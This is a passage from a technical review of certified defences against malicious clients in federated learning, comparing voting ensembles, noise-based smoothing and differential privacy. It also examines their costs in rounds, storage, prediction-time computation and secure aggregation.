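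The new design may improve robustness more than the smaller budget does. Training now runs on the server inside trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor whose code outsiders can verify. Phones upload data instead of updates, so a malicious phone can send false data but can no longer submit a crafted update. In the experiments by Shejwalkar and colleagues, altered data at 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy by at most two points, while crafted updates from 0.01% of clients lowered it by up to ten. They also found that limiting how much data each client may contribute is an effective defence against altered data. Under the new design, certificates against arbitrary updates cover more than an attacker can do, as long as the protected environment is secure. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current environments have known weaknesses.

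### What could tighten the bounds

Research on centralised training has produced several improvements to voting. FLCert carried the basic voting schemes over from training examples to clients, but Finite Aggregation, Run-Off Election, the Lethal Dose Conjecture and the recent framework by Rose and Oprea are all about training examples. The counting arguments rarely depend on what the unit is, so it is fairly easy to see what each would offer if the unit were a client.

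Run-Off Election, which Rezaei and colleagues proposed in 2023, adds a second vote. The models first vote as usual, and then each one votes for whichever of the two leading labels it gives the higher probability. Suppose 200 of 500 models vote for y, 150 for z, 100 for w and 50 for other labels. Ordinary voting certifies y against 25 malicious clients. Suppose also that y would win a run-off against z by 330 to 170 and one against w by 350 to 150. The attacker would need to corrupt at least 80 models to overturn the result against z, but corrupting 50 is enough to keep y out of the run-off by letting both z and w catch up with it. The certified level therefore rises from 25 to 49. The server already holds the models and can compare each one's probabilities for the two labels, so an existing FLCert-D system would need no new training.

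Finite Aggregation can raise the certified level by placing each client in several overlapping groups, say 16 out of 8,000, without making the groups larger. FLCert-D must assume that every malicious client is in a group that voted for y. When a client belongs to 16 groups, some of them will usually have voted for z or w, and the attacker gains less from corrupting those. The certificate adds up the damage each client could do and assumes that the malicious clients are the ones with the highest totals. If the votes in the example above were spread at random among the groups, the certified level would rise from 25 to a little under 30, but each client would have to help train 16 models instead of one.

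Both methods help with close votes, but the limit for a unanimous vote stays at 1/(2k), so neither would let 500 disjoint groups withstand 1,000 attackers.

Wang, Levine and Feizi proposed the Lethal Dose Conjecture in 2022. It states that if an accurate prediction needs at least m clean examples, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/m poisoned ones. They proved it in several special cases. For n clients, the corresponding limit would be of order n/k, where k is the smallest number of clients whose data suffice. Voting tolerates n/(2k) malicious clients, which would be within a constant factor of the best possible.

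For example, suppose 40 of a million clients ever type a certain place name, and all 40 follow it with the same word. If 40 malicious clients type the name and follow it with a different word, no training method can tell which set of clients is honest without outside information. A group needs about 25,000 clients to include one of the honest 40 on average. That allows 40 disjoint groups, and a vote among them can certify robustness to at most 20 attackers. This is half the limit for any method, so a better proof could at most double the certified number in this example.

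If the conjecture is right, tolerating more attackers requires training good models from fewer clients. FLTrust's small clean dataset made this possible on the digits. For language models, pre-training is probably a better route, and FLCert's proof still holds if all groups start from the same public model, as long as no client has influenced it. Xu and Zhang report that pre-training Gboard's small models on synthetic phone messages written by a large language model raised next-word accuracy by 22.8% relative to pre-training on web text, but the advantage was slight after further training on users' data. They still describe that further training as critical, so each group still needs data from clients.

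The framework by Rose and Oprea relaxes a different assumption, that a corrupted group is completely lost. It trains models on random subsamples of the data with noise added, and measures how far an attack can shift the distribution of the resulting training sets. A subsample contributes more to the shift if it contains more poisoned examples and less if the noise hides them well, and one with no poisoned examples contributes nothing. The certificate uses the weighted average of these contributions. Rose and Oprea assume that the attacker can replace examples but not insert or delete them. Without noise, the framework gives the same certificates as ordinary bagging, so it would not by itself improve FLCert-P's bound against arbitrary updates.

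The server could combine voting with clipping and noise inside each random group. Suppose this lets one malicious client change the probability of any vote by at most 0.3, two by at most 0.6, and four or more by any amount. With groups of 500 and a unanimous vote, the average of these limits, weighted by how likely a group is to contain each number of malicious clients, stays below one half until about 0.36% of all clients are malicious, compared with 0.14% for voting alone. In a population of a million, that is roughly 3,600 attackers instead of 1,400. However, a limit of 0.3 per client takes about as much noise as a strict privacy budget for a keyboard model, and here that noise would be spread over only 500 clients instead of a far larger population. The models might then agree too rarely for the higher tolerance to matter.

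## What do the certificates cost in communication, training and storage?

Voting, parameter smoothing and differential privacy all certify a label by comparing many models' answers to the same input. The burden falls partly on the clients during training and partly on whoever runs the models afterwards.

### Rounds per client

In every round that a client joins, it downloads the current model, trains it and uploads an update, so its costs grow in proportion to the number of rounds. With one global model, if the server picks a share β of the clients in each of T rounds, a client joins βT rounds on average. In FLCert, let β_e be the share of a group that takes part in each round, and T_e the number of rounds per group. With disjoint groups, a client joins

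β_e·T_e

rounds. With random groups, there are kN places to fill from n clients, so a client belongs to kN/n groups on average and joins

(kN/n)·β_e·T_e

rounds. FLCert therefore costs a client the same as a single model when kN = n and T_e = βT/β_e.

Cao and colleagues tested this parity on non-IID MNIST with 500 groups. When a single model is trained for 1,000 rounds with 10% of clients in each, a client takes part in 100 rounds on average. FLCert with full participation reaches the same total after 100 rounds. At that point, FLCert-D's certified accuracy with 100 malicious clients was 0.73, and longer training raised it only to 0.74. The main MNIST experiments used 200 rounds, which doubled each client's communication and training for almost no gain in certified accuracy.

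A group's model converged in fewer than 100 rounds, while the single model took roughly 1,000. Cao and colleagues explain that a group's model only has to fit the data of its own group, here about 120 images. Full participation probably helps too, since a group of two trains on the same two clients in every round, whereas the single model trains on a different tenth of the clients each time. But each client took part in only about 100 of the single model's rounds, so the small groups' faster convergence just offsets having every client take part in every round.

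### When the parity fails

When random groups overlap, clients help train more than one model, so the parity no longer holds. Cao and colleagues sampled 500 pairs from 30 clients to certify activity recognition with FLCert-P, so each client helped train about 33 models instead of one. With all 435 possible pairs, each client would help train 29. In the 2021 experiments on digits, which used 500 groups of ten from 1,000 clients, each client helped train five.

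When there are many clients, FLCert can require more client work than a single model, even with disjoint groups. A single model needs a certain amount of client work however many clients exist, so in a large system most clients do very little. FLCert matches this only if each of its N models takes 1/N of that work. It did so on the digits, where the single model used 100,000 client updates in total and each of the 500 groups used 200.

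The condition is hard to meet in the Reddit experiment, which split 80,000 users into 500 groups. The server picked about four users per group in each of 1,000 rounds, so each group used about 4,000 updates and each user joined about 25 rounds on average. A single model trained with 100 users per round over the same 1,000 rounds would use 100,000 updates, or 1.25 rounds per user. FLCert would use about 20 times as many updates in total, and each group would have to finish training in 50 rounds to match the single model.

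Sampling only a few random groups from a large population, as in the earlier example with a million clients, lowers the average load per client but concentrates it on the minority that take part.

### Storing and querying N models

After training, FLCert has to store all N models and query each one for every prediction. The table assumes two bytes per parameter. Cao and colleagues used ResNet-20 with 20 groups on CIFAR-10, and they used 500 groups on the digits. Certifying against 1,000 attackers requires at least 2,000 disjoint groups.

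| Model | One copy | N = 20 | N = 500 | N = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, about 270,000 parameters | 0.54 MB | 11 MB | 270 MB | 1.1 GB |
| One billion parameters | 2 GB | 40 GB | 1 TB | 4 TB |

Storage is negligible for small image networks. But 500 models with a billion parameters each need as much memory and arithmetic per prediction as one model with 500 billion parameters. Training at that size takes a lot of communication with or without a certificate, since 100 rounds of downloads and uploads would move 400 GB through each client.

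Cao and colleagues consider the amount of computation at prediction time acceptable, because 500 models are enough, compression can shrink them, and the models can run in parallel. Running them in parallel shortens the wait but does not reduce the computation. The argument also depends on a server making the predictions. A phone keyboard makes predictions on the phone itself, so every phone would have to download all N models and run them at each word. If the phone sent its text to a server instead, users would lose the privacy that federated learning was meant to give them.

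Stopping the vote count early saves some queries without weakening the certificate. A label that wins ties needs a lead of 200 votes to be certified against 100 malicious clients. If the first 350 of 500 models vote for it, the remaining 150 cannot bring its lead below 200, so the server can skip them.

### Compressing the ensemble

Cao and colleagues suggest compressing the models but don't work out how this affects the guarantee. In most cases, the effect follows from the counting argument. If the server compresses each model separately by a fixed rule, such as rounding every parameter to four bits, a malicious client still affects only its own group's vote. The certificate therefore holds for the compressed models' votes, though some of these may differ from the uncompressed models' votes.

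The proof fails if the compression of one model loses information and depends on the other models. For example, the server might replace the parameters of all 500 models with the nearest entries in a shared table of typical values. One malicious client could then change the table, and therefore every model. The proof still holds if the server stores each model as its exact difference from the average, because it can recover the original models.

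Distillation trains a single student model to reproduce the ensemble's labels on unlabelled inputs. The server then needs only one model and one query per prediction, but the certificate generally does not carry over to the student. Malicious clients may flip the label of any training input on which the ensemble's vote was close, and each flipped label can affect the student's answers to other inputs.

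There is an exception. Suppose the server fixes a set of public inputs and the student's random seed in advance, and trains the student only on the winning labels, not on the vote shares. If every label has a certified security level of at least m, m malicious clients cannot change any of them. Training then produces the same student with or without the attack, so all its predictions, including those on new inputs, are certified against m malicious clients.

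A single close vote lowers the level for the whole student. On IID digits, up to 19% of test images have a level below 100. The server cannot drop inputs with close votes from the training set, because malicious clients can influence which votes are close and would therefore influence which inputs the student learns from.

### Parameter smoothing

*CRFL* needs only one training run. The server clips the model and adds noise to it in each round, which takes a few operations per parameter. The clients do no more work than in FedAvg.

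Most of the overhead comes at prediction time, when the server evaluates 1,000 noisy copies of the model, twice as many as FLCert's 500 models. The server generates the copies once and reuses them for every input. It doesn't have to store them, because it can recreate the noise from saved random seeds. A phone could do the same after downloading one model, but it would still have to run 1,000 evaluations per prediction. For the logistic regression in the CRFL experiments, which has 7,840 weights on MNIST, that takes about eight million multiplications, which is little work for a modern processor. A billion-parameter model would require too much computation for this to be practical.

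More copies give a larger certified radius, but with diminishing returns. Going from 1,000 copies to 4,000 with the same vote shares would raise the radius in the earlier example from 1.29 to 1.45.

SparseFed and FLIP also keep one model, and they query it only once per prediction. In FLIP, the clients do the extra work of searching for possible triggers during training.

### Repeated private training

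User-level differential privacy needs little more communication, training or storage than FedAvg if the server trains only one model and the weaker guarantee for a single run is enough. Certifying a particular label requires an average over many training runs. In their tests, Xie and colleagues used 1,000 runs per setting for this certificate and 100 for their bound on the attacker's success. A system that predicts from this average also has to store and query the models from all the runs.

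Xie and colleagues point out that the runs can proceed in parallel on several graphics processors. This helps researchers who simulate the clients, but in a real deployment the clients do the training, so extra processors at the server do not reduce their work. The privacy budgets also add up. For 1,000 runs at ε = 0.63, the total is 630, which provides no meaningful protection.

Fewer runs give a weaker certificate. With ε = 0.1, negligible δ and full confidence in every model, 1,000 runs certify robustness against at most 14 malicious clients at 99% confidence, and 100 runs certify it against at most eight.

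The next table compares the schemes for 1,000 clients, assuming that a model trained on all clients takes 1,000 rounds at 10% participation and a model trained on a group takes 100 rounds at full participation.

| Scheme | Rounds per client | Models stored | Evaluations per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One FedAvg model | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| FLCert-D, 500 groups | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| FLCert-P, 500 random groups of ten | 500 | 500 | 500 |
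| *CRFL*, 1,000 noisy copies | 100 | 1 | 1,000 |
| User-level privacy, 1,000 runs | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The last row would be far lower for easy tasks. Xie and colleagues needed only three rounds per run to train a model to tell zeros from ones at ε = 0.63, so 1,000 runs required about 300 rounds from each client.

### "Hundreds of subsampled models"

Fang and Chen tested their F3BA attack on CRFL but not on the 2021 voting ensemble, because the ensemble needs "hundreds of subsampled models" and is "computationally challenging in practical use". The CRFL paper also contrasts its single run with the hundreds that voting requires.

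The figure is about right for the 2021 method. Fang and Chen's 20 clients include four malicious ones. If the server trained each model on a random pair of clients, it would need at least 115 models, all predicting the same label, to certify that label against those four at the error rate Cao and colleagues used for 10,000 test images. Training a model on every possible pair would take 190 models.

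Disjoint pairs of clients would have required only ten models. A vote among those models can certify a label against four malicious clients if nine choose it, and training them would require no more of each client than training a single model for the same number of rounds at full participation. Accuracy is a greater obstacle here than computation, because each model would learn from only a tenth of the data and it is unclear whether nine of the ten would often agree on CIFAR-10.

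### Secure aggregation in small groups

Secure aggregation hides each client's update inside a sum, and the protection depends on how many clients contribute. FedAvg needs only the sum, so each FLCert group could run its own secure aggregation. But in a group of two, each client can subtract its own update and learn the other's. If the shared parameter rises from 1 to 1.25 and a client knows that it sent 0.2, its equally weighted partner must have sent 0.3. Xie and colleagues note that updates can leak sensitive information about the data used to compute them. The risk in small groups is an inference from how the two methods work, and Cao and colleagues do not report it.

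Hashing makes the problem worse. When 1,000 clients are assigned at random to 500 groups, about 135 of them, on average, are alone in their group. The group's sum is then just that client's update, so the server sees it directly. The server could make the groups equal in size, but if a client's group depends on who else has registered, one fake registration might move honest clients between groups and invalidate the proof.

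Larger groups improve privacy only if the server picks enough members per round. The Reddit groups had 160 users on average, but each sum would cover only about four. If the server instead trained a single model and picked a tenth of 1,000 clients per round, each update would be hidden among 100. Picking more members per round improves privacy but requires each client to take part in more rounds, while forming more groups to tolerate more attackers reduces the number of updates in each sum.

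When groups overlap, a server that sees only the sum of each group's updates can still work out individual clients' updates. If all groups start from the same model with the same random seed, as in the FLCert experiments, a client may well compute the same first update for every group it belongs to. Suppose each pair of clients among a, b and c forms a group, and the first updates sum to 0.5 for a and b, 0.6 for a and c, and 0.7 for b and c. The server can then solve for the individual updates, which are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Giving each group a different starting model and seed, fixed in advance, prevents this calculation, and the certificate still holds.

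CRFL works better with secure aggregation because the server never needs an individual update. User-level privacy does not work with it, since the server has to see each update to clip it. If clients clipped their own updates, a malicious client could skip the clipping, and the robustness certificate would no longer hold.
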